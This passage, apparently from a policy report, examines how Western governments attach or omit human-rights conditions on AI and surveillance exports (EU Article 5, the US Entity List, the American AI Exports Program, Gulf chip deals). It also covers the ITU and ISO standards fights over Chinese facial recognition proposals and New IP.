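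## Conditions that democracies attach to AI sales

Chinese suppliers rarely ask how a buyer will treat its own residents, so it matters whether Western governments do. Before 2025, the United States and the European Union both had rules that let officials refuse a sale on human rights grounds. These rules dealt mainly with spyware, internet monitoring and a few notorious companies, and officials applied them unevenly. Most of the rules still exist. The conditions that Washington has added since 2025 are often strict, but they concern smuggling, cybersecurity and China.

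### How a rights-based control works

A government can put a product on a control list, so that exporters need a licence to ship it. It can also use an end-use control, which depends on what the buyer will do with the product. End-use controls suit surveillance AI because most of it has both lawful and repressive uses. A control is rights-based if officials must consider repression as well as traditional concerns such as missiles.

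Many control lists start with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) to control. In December 2013 its members added internet surveillance systems and "intrusion software", which defeats a device's defences, according to the *Wassenaar Arrangement* article on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of the Wikipedia entry. Each member has to write the list into its own law. The United States didn't issue its rule on intrusion software until 2021, partly because security researchers had objected that an earlier draft would restrict their tools.

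The Wassenaar Arrangement's stated aim is to prevent "destabilising accumulations" of arms and dual-use goods, so it has no human rights test. Officials must review sales of listed products, but national law determines whether they consider the risk to dissidents. The group includes Russia but not China or Israel, although Israel has chosen to follow its lists.

The 2013 entries remain, but members now find it hard to add to them. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that a Russian veto blocked several additions, and that more states and the EU have adopted the blocked controls on their own. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) announced changes to controls on lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment and parachutes, among other things, but not on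 surveillance software. The members' next plenary is due in December 2026.

### Europe's Article 5

European law comes closer to a rights test. Article 5 of the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation lets authorities stop a sale of surveillance technology that is not on a control list. The product must count as a cyber-surveillance item, which law firm Akin Gump's summary *Guidelines on the Export of Cyber-surveillance Items Under Article 5* describes as a tool for covert monitoring or data analysis. There must also be a risk that the buyer will use it for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law.

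A national authority that sees such a risk can tell the exporter to apply for a licence. An exporter whose own checks find the risk must notify the authority, which then decides whether the sale needs a licence. Under Article 5(3), a member state can also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds to suspect the risk. The EU publishes these national measures, most recently in *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

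The European Commission issued guidelines in October 2024 that mainly explain when exporters should alert the authorities, according to SIPRI. The guidelines are not legally binding (law firm Hughes Hubbard, *EU Commission publishes new guidelines on scope of catch all controls*). The trade journal WorldECR (2024) quotes the Commission's view that facial recognition tools able to monitor or analyse stored video "could fall within the scope" of the definition.

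The requirement that surveillance be covert is open to interpretation. A police camera on a pole with a sign beneath it is hardly covert, so an ordinary safe city system might escape Article 5, but software that searches last year's footage for one woman's visits to a clinic might be covered. The exporter makes the first judgment, and it loses money if it decides the sale is risky. The EU also treats its own residents differently from people abroad. Its AI Act restricts police use of live facial recognition in Europe but does not stop European companies from selling the technology elsewhere.

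It is difficult to tell how often anyone uses Article 5 to block a sale. In 2024, authorities blocked 487 dual-use transactions worth a total of €200 million, about a quarter of one per cent of the €77.6 billion in trade they authorised. These figures come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), and Mulassano summarises them in the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. But they cover dual-use goods of every kind, and most of the refusals may have had nothing to do with repression.

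Human Rights Watch thinks the EU's controls on surveillance exports are failing. According to a summary by the regional network Balkan CSD, the group's 2026 report traced sales of hacking software and interception equipment from EU countries, including Bulgaria and Poland, to Azerbaijan, Rwanda, Serbia, and Bosnia and Herzegovina, among others. The Commission's guidelines also separate reporting on types of technology from reporting on destinations, according to Inside Telecom's *EU Failing to Curb Surveillance Exports to Rights-Abusing Regimes, Report Warns*. A reader might learn that a country licensed some interception equipment and that it licensed something for Rwanda, but not whether this was the same sale. A Commission spokesperson responded that the Commission "attaches great importance" to the issue and that the rules must evolve with security risks.

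Article 5 is still in force. In June 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced an overall evaluation of the regulation and planned a public consultation for July. Member states could use the review to tighten or loosen the rights test.

### American blacklists and a voluntary code

The American government's strongest tool against surveillance companies was the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell to a listed company, and the Commerce Department usually denies it. In October 2019, under the first Trump administration, the department listed 28 Chinese organisations over abuses in Xinjiang, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. The Biden administration added spyware companies such as NSO Group.

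A listing restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers. Hikvision could no longer freely buy American components, but it could still sell cameras to any foreign police force that wanted them. Listing works better on companies that depend on American parts, investors or goodwill. Sandvine, the Canadian company whose equipment Pakistan had used to filter the web, was listed in February 2024 and removed that October. By then, according to the Commerce Department, it had left 32 countries, was leaving 24 more and had put human rights experts in its leadership. This is one of the clearest cases of a rights-based penalty changing a seller's behavior. The change came too late to help Pakistanis, because Geedge had already replaced Sandvine there.

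In October 2020, under the first Trump administration, the Commerce Department also told officials to consider human rights when reviewing almost every kind of licence application. Previously, the emphasis had been on police equipment. In July 2024 the department proposed requiring licences for facial recognition systems designed for mass surveillance and crowd scanning. The rule would have covered a central part of many safe city systems, but the department had not made it final when President Biden left office.

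At the first Summit for Democracy in December 2021, the United States, Australia, Denmark and Norway launched the Export Controls and Human Rights Initiative to persuade other exporters to adopt similar controls. Some two dozen governments endorsed its code of conduct in March 2023, promising to consider human rights when reviewing exports that could be misused for serious abuses, to consult companies and rights groups, and to share information about risks. The code is voluntary and has no penalties. Some of its supporters, such as Costa Rica, sell hardly any surveillance technology, while Israel, where the spyware maker NSO Group is based, did not endorse it.

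The 2019 American listings have outlasted two changes of president, and NSO Group is still on the list. The code's position in 2026 is less certain. It was not among the 66 bodies and agreements that President Trump ordered agencies to leave in January, and his administration does not appear to have renounced it. But the summits that produced it have stopped, and a voluntary code can easily lapse if no large government calls the meetings. The Commerce Department also did not mention the code when it set the rules for its new export programme.

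### The American AI Exports Program

President Trump ordered the creation of the American AI Exports Program in Executive Order 14320 on 23 July 2025, to extend American leadership in AI and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. The Commerce Department explained in the Federal Register that companies had to form groups offering full-stack AI packages, name target countries, say who would build and run the data centres, and comply with export controls and end-user policies.

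That October the department asked the public 28 questions about the programme and received 238 comments. None of the questions concerned the people an exported system might be used to monitor or judge. But officials did ask what conditions, beyond those already in law, companies should meet to get federal support, so commenters could have proposed human rights conditions.

Several think tanks that answered were more concerned with China. FDD's *American AI Exports Program* (2025) presented the programme as a chance for the United States to secure its lead. CNAS (2025) wanted "responsible AI diffusion built on effective national security standards". For packages that give foreign countries large amounts of computing power, IFP recommended baseline safeguards such as customer verification, cybersecurity requirements and measures against chip smuggling. IFP also suggested giving buyers tools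 to test American models themselves, which would help a government that cared about bias, though IFP's purpose was to build trust in American products.

The department opened its call for proposals on 1 April 2026. Each group needs an American lead company, called the anchor member, and must cover all five layers of the package. The department presumes that a package meets its American-content goal if at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value is American. With narrow exceptions, the model must either belong to a company mostly owned and controlled by Americans or be an open-weight model that an American-controlled company deploys and supports. Neither members nor open-weight models can come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

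In the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), the department gave four criteria for choosing packages:

1. observance of the programme's rules;
2. likely contribution to the aims of Executive Order 14320;
3. national security, including export controls, end use, end user and cybersecurity;
4. cybersecurity design and alignment with American or comparable standards.

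Officials can weigh these factors differently for each proposal, but they have no human-rights or rule-of-law test to apply. The closest thing in the call is a request that companies describe their privacy and security measures, but its stated purpose is to secure the software and AI systems. Such measures could protect a police database from hackers even if it held a file on every opposition activist. Officials could consider repression as an end-use issue, but only as part of national security.

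The programme's design makes it difficult to check buyers at this stage. Companies in these standing groups do not have to name a buyer, because the department wants packages that diplomats can offer in many countries. The department acknowledges that applicants may not yet know their end users. Export licences could allow a check later, and the 2020 instruction to consider human rights might then matter. But much ordinary software needs no licence, and the department's examples of suitable applications include law, defence and government administration.

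In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals for American AI Exports* (2026), William Kimmitt, the official in charge of the programme, says he hopes it will build the world's AI infrastructure on "American technology, standards, and values". He doesn't say which values. He might mean that American companies answer to courts, shareholders and a free press, and that this influences what they sell. That would be a fair argument, but the department didn't ask applicants for evidence of it. The administration's rule on politically neutral models covers what federal agencies buy, and it doesn't test how foreign police use AI either.

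Companies submitted 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports* (2026). On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department chose the first 33 packages. By then the programme had become the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls all AI "Super Intelligence", or SI. The packages' 19 lead companies include Microsoft, IBM and Palo Alto Networks, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). Selected companies get government help finding customers but no guarantee of a contract.

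American commercial diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu", according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). One package combines Salesforce's cloud service with data management and AI agents that run on its own and other companies' models. If the other packages are also this different from a network of street cameras, the missing rights test may matter less for police surveillance than for decisions about benefits, permits or school places.

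A separate route opened on 30 November for groups formed around a particular foreign deal. These groups need to supply only the layers that the deal requires. On this route, the department will know who the buyer is and could ask how it will use the system. A ministry that wanted only an application for its police could also buy through this route.

### Security conditions on chips

American conditions on AI sales can be demanding, as the Gulf data-centre deals show. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, subject to security and reporting requirements. A year later it agreed to authorise up to 300,000 chips for Qatar through 2028. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), 100,000 of these are for Qatar's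 national AI company and 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies will run.

The department says the Qatar deal, like earlier ones in the region, has strict requirements on who can enter the building, who can use the chips remotely, and how the operator verifies its customers' identities ("know your customer" checks). The department's export control bureau will monitor compliance continuously. The conditions should make it harder for a Chinese company to rent the chips through a front company. They wouldn't obviously stop Qatar's interior ministry from using the chips to analyse its critics' messages, since the ministry would have no need to hide its identity. The department has announced no condition on domestic surveillance.

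Concern about China in Gulf deals predates the current administration. Biden officials helped arrange Microsoft's 2024 agreement to invest $1.5 billion in G42, and a central aim was to remove Chinese equipment from the Emirati company's systems. The Biden administration talked more about democracy elsewhere, but it also put security first when dealing with a rich autocratic partner.

The November 2026 chip rule takes the same approach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that sells large amounts of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their parent companies, have their headquarters in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions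 on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 such countries, including China, Iran and Sudan. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days to get a licence if they want to continue.

This is an end-use control, like Europe's Article 5, and it even requires data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but officials are worried about different uses. The bureau names weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and "weaponized disinformation". Its release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the aim as stopping companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

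The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau sees a high risk that buyers there will divert them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Brazil, a democracy, faced new restrictions in the same month that Qatar, which is ruled by an unelected monarch, secured its 300,000 chips. This is consistent with a policy aimed at smuggling, but a policy based on rights would be unlikely to have produced it.

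The rule formally cancels the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. The government never enforced the Diffusion Rule, whose stated legal ground was regional stability. The present administration has therefore kept security as the main concern in chip controls, rather than replacing a rights-based system with a security-based one. Since 2025 it has also built the new export programme around security.

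### How much there was to lose

Western and Israeli companies sold repressive tools throughout the years when their governments promoted democracy most actively. The French company Amesys supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with a system for monitoring the internet. Files leaked in 2015 showed that the Italian spyware maker Hacking Team had sold to Sudan and Ethiopia, and Italy withdrew the company's general export licence only in 2016. Israel's defence ministry licensed NSO Group's sales to governments that went on to spy on journalists.

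These cases weaken any claim that the retreat from norm promotion has opened a market that democracies used to keep closed, but they don't show that the conditions were worthless. Italy's decision and Sandvine's departure from dozens of countries came after publicity had embarrassed a seller. That publicity often came from the kind of researchers and journalists that American democracy aid helped to fund. Licensing officials rarely discover on their own that a foreign intelligence agency has lied about a purchase. Even if every legal condition remains, fewer people may now be looking for the evidence that would make officials apply those conditions.

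### Would American systems replace worse ones?

Supporters of the export programme can argue against a rights test. If a government is going to buy AI anyway, its residents may be better off if it buys from an American company than from one that runs other countries' censorship equipment remotely from China. American cloud companies can also withdraw service after the sale and, as IFP points out, check customers' identities and record basic usage, whereas a company that ships chips gives up most of that control.

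A company can protect people's rights by cutting off access to its technology. In September 2025 Microsoft relied on its own terms of service to disable some services for an Israeli military unit, in response to a Guardian report that the unit was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Washington could require such terms as a condition of federal support, but it hasn't done so in the export programme.

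The displacement argument also holds only if the American system replaces another one. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) calls for the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft, and warns against simply approving deals that companies would pursue anyway. IFP's figures give some support to that concern. American companies already accounted for more than half of the investment in AI data centres outside the United States in 2025. The two American agencies most likely to finance exports have about $305 billion to spend over six years on projects of every kind, while the largest American cloud companies expect to invest $650 billion in AI in 2026 alone.

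An example with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose ten governments are interested in an AI surveillance system. If no American company makes an offer, six buy a Chinese system and four buy nothing. If each Chinese system does 10 units of harm to residents' rights, the total harm is 60.

- If all ten buy an American system that does 8 units of harm, the total rises to 80, because four governments now have a system they would otherwise have lacked.
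- If conditions reduce the harm to 4 units but drive two of the six governments back to China, the total is 8 × 4 + 2 × 10 = 52.
- If the American system does only 5 units of harm without any conditions, the total is 50, and the conditions weren't worth the lost sales.

The argument works if American systems are already much better for residents, or if almost every buyer would otherwise have bought from China. The evidence for either condition is weak. In the trade study, elections worsened in countries that bought surveillance AI in years of unrest, whether it was American or Chinese. Governments also combine suppliers, as Saudi Arabia has done, so a ministry could put its files on an American cloud and keep its Chinese cameras.

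Displacement is most plausible in countries where Chinese and American suppliers compete closely. The Commerce Department favours proposals for markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. IFP suggests concentrating on places such as Brazil, Egypt and Indonesia, and spending less on the European Union and the Gulf, where American companies are already strong. Yet the chip rule has since put licence requirements on Brazil and Indonesia. The exemption for American companies will reduce the effect, but local companies that want to buy chips directly may look for other suppliers.

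### Would conditions send buyers to China?

Any seller that sets conditions risks losing customers to one that doesn't. A writer for Lawfare sees American chip controls as a warning. Three years of restrictions did not open a lasting gap with China. Chinese open-weight models went from less than 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many AI models, to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models by 2026. The writer thinks the controls may even have sped up the loss of America's lead.

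This evidence is relevant but not conclusive for government buyers. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can switch models in minutes and care a lot about price. The chip controls also tried to deny China a product altogether, which is different from selling to Kenya on condition that a judge approves face searches. Chinese models might have become just as popular without the controls because they are cheap and good.

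The Gulf deals suggest that governments will accept intrusive conditions to get something they badly want. Qatar has agreed to let a foreign government monitor who uses its data centres. But its rulers lose little by keeping Chinese companies out, whereas a condition that stopped them from tracking their own critics would limit their power at home. Less autocratic buyers may also resent such terms. IFP warns that many governments want American technology without depending on America, and that they can see even long-term partnerships as coercive.

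The United States has the most bargaining power when it sells advanced chips and the cloud services that run on them, because few other countries can supply equivalents at scale. It has much less when it sells cameras and face-matching software, which buyers can get from many countries. A rights condition on a Gulf data centre would therefore be easier to enforce than one on an ordinary safe city system, whose buyer could turn to another supplier, as Pakistan did.

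## International technical standards

A technical standard can affect what every seller offers, whereas a government that dislikes one seller's conditions can often buy from another. Western critics have worried about this since 2019, when Chinese companies were drafting facial recognition standards at the ITU. The companies failed to get ITU approval for the standard that caused the most alarm, but the ITU has approved other surveillance standards that attracted much less attention.

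### How the ITU, ISO and IEC approve a standard

Work on an ITU standard begins when a government or member company submits a contribution, a paper proposing new work or wording. The paper goes to a study group of experts, which divides its subject into numbered "Questions". In Study Group 16, Question 12 dealt with video surveillance. If the group accepts a proposal, the ITU registers it as a work item, and editors revise the draft from meeting to meeting. Drafting and approval typically take about two years, according to Biometric Update's *Standards for biometric surveillance being drafted for ITU by Chinese businesses*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation.

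The ITU approves most technical Recommendations through the faster of its two procedures. The study group consents to the draft, members have a few weeks to comment online, and the ITU approves it unless somebody raises a serious objection. An ITU standard on AI in vehicles, *Use cases and requirements for multimedia communication enabled vehicle systems* (2021), went to the study group for consent at the end of April 2021, according to an ITU meeting document, and was approved on 13 June.

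The slower route is for texts with implications for policy or regulation. It gives governments several months to consult at home, and a single delegation can block approval by objecting at the final meeting. A government that dislikes a draft can therefore gain a lot by arguing that it belongs on this route.

ITIF, a Washington think tank close to the technology industry, complains in its *Comments to the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights* that only members, including companies that pay to join, can read drafts, which it says makes it harder for outsiders to challenge a bad proposal. Mehwish Ansari of the rights group Article 19 told the Financial Times that the meetings had "virtually no human rights, consumer protection, or data protection experts present".

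ISO and IEC write their standards for information technology, including biometrics, in a joint committee. Each country decides its position in a national committee. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. No single country has a veto, but one with many well-prepared experts can gain influence within the rules.

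China prepares carefully for international standards meetings. SESEC's *China's Biometrics Standardization Technical Committee (SAC/TC28/SC37) 2025 Review* (2026), from a European office that follows Chinese standards policy, describes the country's national committee on biometrics. SenseTime, which the United States blacklisted in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang, leads the committee's face recognition group, and Huawei is a deputy leader. The committee sent experts to the international meeting in Wellington in January 2025 and pushed Chinese-led proposals again in Singapore that July. SenseTime therefore has strong influence over China's position, though it does not control what other countries accept.

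### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

ITIF thinks that critics overestimate the influence of standards because nobody has to use them. It argues that if China got the ITU to adopt a facial recognition standard that enabled ethnic profiling, the United States and Britain could reject it, and companies would ignore a standard that was no use in their main markets. Russia and several Middle Eastern countries have tried and failed to make ITU Recommendations mandatory for internet companies and network operators.

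The argument works well for phones, which manufacturers want to sell everywhere, but less well for a safe city system, because a supplier can win a contract in Lahore whether or not American regulators would accept the product. Richard Wingfield of Global Partners Digital, a British rights organisation, told the Financial Times that African states tend to go along with proposals from China and the ITU because they lack the resources to develop standards themselves.

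A buyer can make a voluntary standard binding on bidders by requiring it in a tender. Governments already discuss using procurement this way. The Internet Society's *World Telecommunication Development Conference 2025 (WTDC-25) Summary Issues Matrix* (2025) reports that ITU members were invited at the conference to consider how public procurement could speed up the move to IPv6, a newer system of internet addresses. IPv6 is harmless, but a police ministry could do the same with a standard for cameras.

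Lenders could also require borrowers to use a particular standard. Tom Duesterberg of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, says in Axios' *China's move on face-recognition standards* that China offers poorer countries equipment and funding on condition that they use its standards. He doesn't name a contract with that condition. The known terms of the Chinese loan behind Ecuador's camera network cover oil sales and repayment.

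Trade law also adds some pressure to adopt international standards, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires governments to base their technical regulations on them where suitable ones exist. But the agreement exempts the specifications that governments write for their own purchases, so it should matter less for police cameras than for equipment the public buys.

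### How a specification can carry a value

The 2019 proposals, from companies including ZTE, the camera maker Dahua and the state-owned China Telecom, covered facial recognition, video monitoring, and the surveillance of cities and vehicles. The facial recognition draft required systems to store detected features, including race, skin colour, birthmarks and scars, in a database, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech companies are shaping UN facial recognition standards*.

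The draft also suggested that police could examine people in public spaces, employers could check attendance, and the authorities could find wanted criminals by comparing "the country's fugitive library with the local population library". Human rights lawyers objected that this was policy, not a technical specification. They had a point, because the comparison works only if the authorities already hold pictures of every local resident, and few democracies have chosen to give their police such a collection.

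There are innocent reasons for some of this. Axios points out that facial recognition can identify missing people and that different brands need common file formats to work together. Police in many countries already note scars and skin colour in descriptions of suspects, and a standard could reasonably specify how to record such details for forces that want them. Requiring every system to record them builds a value into the standard, because a supplier who leaves race out for a customer that never wanted it would no longer comply.

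In 2012 the ITU approved a standard for deep packet inspection, which looks inside data as it crosses a network, and included an option for inspecting encrypted traffic. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), by contrast, treats pervasive monitoring as an attack that its protocols should resist, and has long refused to consider requirements for wiretapping. Engineers in both organisations were solving technical problems, but the ITU's work makes it easier for a government to read messages, while the IETF's makes it harder.

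A standard can also leave value choices to the buyer. iTeh Standards' *Use of biometrics in video surveillance systems* describes an ISO and IEC standard for face recognition in surveillance systems. The standard gives advice on the watchlist, such as choosing images of sufficient quality and allowing for the effect of the list's size on performance. A police force could follow all of this advice and still use a watchlist made up entirely of trade unionists.

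In *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit*, the Global Network Initiative objects that some AI standards defer to "applicable legal requirements" instead of international human rights norms. In Pakistan, where the law lets investigators seize data without a judge's approval, a supplier could meet such a standard while giving residents little protection. Standards committees have a decent reason to defer to national law, because engineers have no mandate to overrule a parliament, and a standard that tried to would probably not get enough votes.

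### What happened to the Chinese proposals

China Telecom proposed requirements for face recognition systems in September 2017. That November the ITU registered a separate work item on face recognition in surveillance, and its editors produced an updated draft in October 2019, a few weeks before the Financial Times story. Judging by its title and timing, this is almost certainly the draft the newspaper described.

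*Requirements for face recognition application in visual surveillance systems* (2017), an ITU work item, never became a Recommendation. According to the ITU, it moved to the slower approval route in March 2020, a decision confirmed that June, and the group agreed to stop work on it in April 2021. The ITU doesn't say who asked for either step. Bad publicity and objections from governments are the obvious explanation, although the editors may have given up on a text that any delegation could now block.

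In the same month, China Mobile, China Telecom and Huawei proposed requirements for "intelligent" surveillance cameras, which analyse the pictures they take (ITU, *Propose to initiate a new work item F.IVS-ISC*, 2021). The proposal appears to have led to ITU's *Requirements for intelligent surveillance cameras in intelligent video surveillance systems* (2022), a Recommendation published 20 months later and still in force. It sorts the cameras' analysis functions and sets requirements for grading them. Grades help buyers who can't test cameras, but if the top grade requires the most analysis, a cautious ministry that asks for the best may get functions it had no plan to use.

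The ITU approved its *Requirements for big data-enhanced visual surveillance services* in May 2019, months before the press took an interest. The document covers the analysis of large amounts of video and sensor data to find footage, detect events and make a "status prediction". The ITU revised its general Recommendation on video surveillance that November.

Another item, on recognising vehicles in surveillance footage, has been on the fast route since 2018 but was still unfinished in September 2024, when the ITU carried it over into the next study period. Two of its three editors also edited the face recognition draft.

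The companies failed to secure the text on how police should handle facial data, but they did secure at least one describing what a camera should be able to do. ITIF judged that China had often been ineffective at the ITU because its submissions were weak and it struggled to find genuine support, but warned that this could change. Many of the early warnings relied on counts of Chinese proposals, which would not have shown these differences.

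The dates also fit badly with the idea that American norm promotion was keeping such standards from passing. The ITU approved the deep packet inspection standard in 2012, a year after Hillary Clinton helped launch the Freedom Online Coalition. The face recognition draft moved to the slower route during Trump's first term, and the camera Recommendation passed under Biden. American diplomats may have helped stop the face recognition draft, but there is no public evidence that they did.

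### New IP

The clearest case of successful resistance concerns New IP, Huawei officials' 2019 proposal to replace the protocol that carries internet traffic. Huawei said it would meet technical needs that today's internet serves badly. ITIF describes it as a centralised design that would make equipment vendors and governments gatekeepers, with obvious risks of censorship and surveillance.

According to ITIF, China wanted the Asian countries at the ITU to present the idea together. When they couldn't agree, Malaysia took the lead. China also used its telecoms projects in Africa to build support there. Western companies noticed the proposal and alerted the American government late in the process. The United States, the European Union and its member states, and other countries then joined forces to defeat it.

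ITIF supports the American approach to standards, so its account may favor Washington, but the sequence of events is still informative. The companies that raised the alarm were watching the ITU because they would have lost money if the internet's design had changed, and they will keep watching whatever Washington's position on democracy. But no American company would lose much if a camera standard included a field for race, so companies have little commercial reason to object to one.

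### Back to basics in Baku

American policy at the ITU changed in 2025. According to Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, the US delegation told the ITU's development conference in Baku, Azerbaijan, that November that it was leaving several ad hoc negotiating groups because their talks had become ideological or political. The delegation called on the ITU to go "back to basics" and rejected references to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030, as an infringement of sovereignty. It also opposed broad references to climate change, diversity and gender, while affirming its support for equality and non-discrimination.

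The American telecoms regulator Olivia Trusty was much milder in her prepared speech, *U.S. Policy Statement* (2025). She asked the ITU to deliver on its "clearly defined core mandates" and endorsed its American secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, for a second term. That June, the United States had called the development goals "a program of soft global governance" in its *U.S. Comments on the 3rd Draft Report by the ITU Secretary-General* (2025), and argued that removing them would make no material difference to the ITU's work.

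Parts of this position are reasonable. The ITU coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits, and its members have long disagreed about how far it should go beyond that. When Russia and China wanted the ITU to have more say over the internet, the main American defence was to insist on a narrow mandate. In Dubai in 2012, more than 50 countries, including the United States and European governments, refused treaty changes of that kind.

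The American objections also did not target human rights as such. In April 2025 the United States credited the UN's digital process with helping people exercise their rights online as they do offline, while rejecting the development goals, in a statement to a UN commission (United States, 2025). The Baku conference belongs to the part of the ITU that trains and advises poorer countries. That part doesn't write equipment standards, so the statement in Baku could not directly change what a camera does.

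The indirect effect could be larger. A delegation that regards extra social language as a distraction is unlikely to push for human rights checks in a study group's working methods. Alais sees Baku as an early sign of the withdrawals announced in January 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition had used the ITU's standards assembly in New Delhi to say that technical standards should rest on international human rights law, fifteen months before the United States announced that it would leave the coalition.

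### The Europeans and the Seoul Statement

European governments have meanwhile become more active. In May 2025 all 27 EU countries and the EU itself submitted a paper on human rights and technical standardisation to the advisory group that oversees the ITU's standards work. Of the 20 papers at that meeting, Chinese companies or ministries sponsored or co-sponsored seven, including one on coordinating the ITU's work on AI. Russia submitted three, including one on keeping to the standards sector's mandate. No American government body or company submitted any, according to the ITU's list (ITU, 2025).

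A second paper, ITU's *Follow up to the Human Rights and Standardization* (2026), came in January 2026 and lists 30 countries as sponsors, after Ukraine, Georgia and Montenegro joined. Britain, Canada, Australia and Japan did not sign either paper. Georgia's support shows that signing requires little commitment, since the Open Government Partnership permanently suspended the country three months later. Only ITU members can read the papers. Alais says that the Europeans want practical tools that fit within the ITU's existing mandate and budget, which would make it harder for Washington to dismiss them as ideology.

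ISO, IEC and the ITU also jointly committed, in the Seoul Statement of 2 December 2025, to take account of how AI affects people in society and to "deepen the understanding" of how standards and human rights interact, according to ANSI's *International Standards Organizations Issue Seoul Statement on AI Standards* (2025). They issued the statement at a summit that ISO expected to draw more than 300 people from 65 countries, according to its *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025).

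The wording recognises that human rights are universal, which goes further than deferring to each country's law. But a promise to deepen an understanding is easy to keep. The statement would matter more if it led the three organisations to change their procedures, for example by requiring a rights assessment before a study group starts work on a surveillance standard. The ITU's standards director reported the statement to the advisory group in January 2026, at the same meeting that received the second European paper.

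### Doha, November 2026

The Plenipotentiary Conference, the ITU's highest body, meets every four years to elect the ITU's leaders and set its priorities. Its three-week meeting in Doha in November 2026, a year after the Baku statement, was the first good opportunity to see whether the United States had isolated itself. Fiona Alexander, a former American official who worked on telecoms policy for almost 20 years, had warned earlier in the year that it might. In *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, she and a co-author wrote that "a vote of one does not win at the ITU" and that a delegation that reflexively rejects certain phrases will be left out of the discussion.

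Bogdan-Martin ran unopposed for a second term at the ITU and won 164 of 173 votes, according to Telecompaper's *ITU member states return Bogdan-Martin for second term unopposed*. The United States and China both won seats on the ITU's governing council and on the board that settles disputes over radio frequencies, while Russia won a seat on neither.

Alexander (2026) concluded in *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* that democracies now control the ITU's leadership and that Europe and the Trump administration are cooperating there despite their other disputes. The new leadership includes an Estonian, a Frenchman and a Japanese head of standardisation, but the deputy secretary-general comes from Bahrain, a monarchy. Elected leaders also have less influence on a camera standard than the experts who attend the study group, since governments, rather than ITU staff, stopped New IP.

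The conference's priorities are harder to interpret. *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (Gibson, 2026) lists secure and interoperable AI, support for international AI standards, and AI-enabled "smart sustainable cities". The list also includes climate change, against Washington's wishes, but omits human rights. That omission may reflect American indifference, opposition from autocracies or the habits of an engineering agency. A comparison with earlier conferences would be needed to tell which.

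The full decisions might settle some of this, but the ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users. CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reports that 158 of the 179 countries attending signed the text. The ITU's announcement did not explain how members resolved their disputes over its role in running the internet.

### Has the American retreat tilted standards?

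The retreat can have made standards more favourable to state control only if the United States had been defending rights in the committees. Alais reports that European governments sought American support for this under Biden, largely without success. His is a single account without examples, but it fits Brookings's 2022 advice that the State Department start proposing alternative facial recognition standards. Washington was willing to endorse the principle, as the coalition's New Delhi declaration shows, but it may have done less when committees considered particular drafts.

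If Alais is right, the American retreat has done little harm in the standards committees so far, and may even have helped by pushing the Europeans to organise. They can block some drafts without American help, because one determined government can stop a draft on the ITU's slower route. They would find it harder to pass a standard that protects people, such as one making audit logs compulsory, because that takes broad agreement, and American diplomats were better than most at gathering votes.

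The fast route is vulnerable because objections depend on someone reading the draft, and New IP got a long way before Western governments reacted. The Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future* argues that Washington used to drive consensus on inclusive internet governance at the UN and has stopped trying to collaborate. If American experts also pay less attention to the surveillance committees, a bad draft could pass before anyone moves it to the slower route. There is no sign yet that this has happened, but standards take about two years, so drafts begun after the policy change are only now reaching approval.

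It's also unclear how much these texts affect buyers. Nobody seems to have counted how many governments have adopted ITU surveillance standards in law or named them in contracts. A database that the ITU, ISO, IEC and others launched in 2025 holds more than 700 AI standards and reports, according to Digital Watch's *High-level AI Standards panel*, but that figure doesn't measure adoption. ITIF could not tell who uses the 2012 deep packet inspection standard. If hardly anyone does, then the ITU did not shape filters like Geedge's, and a better standard would not have helped the people they censor.

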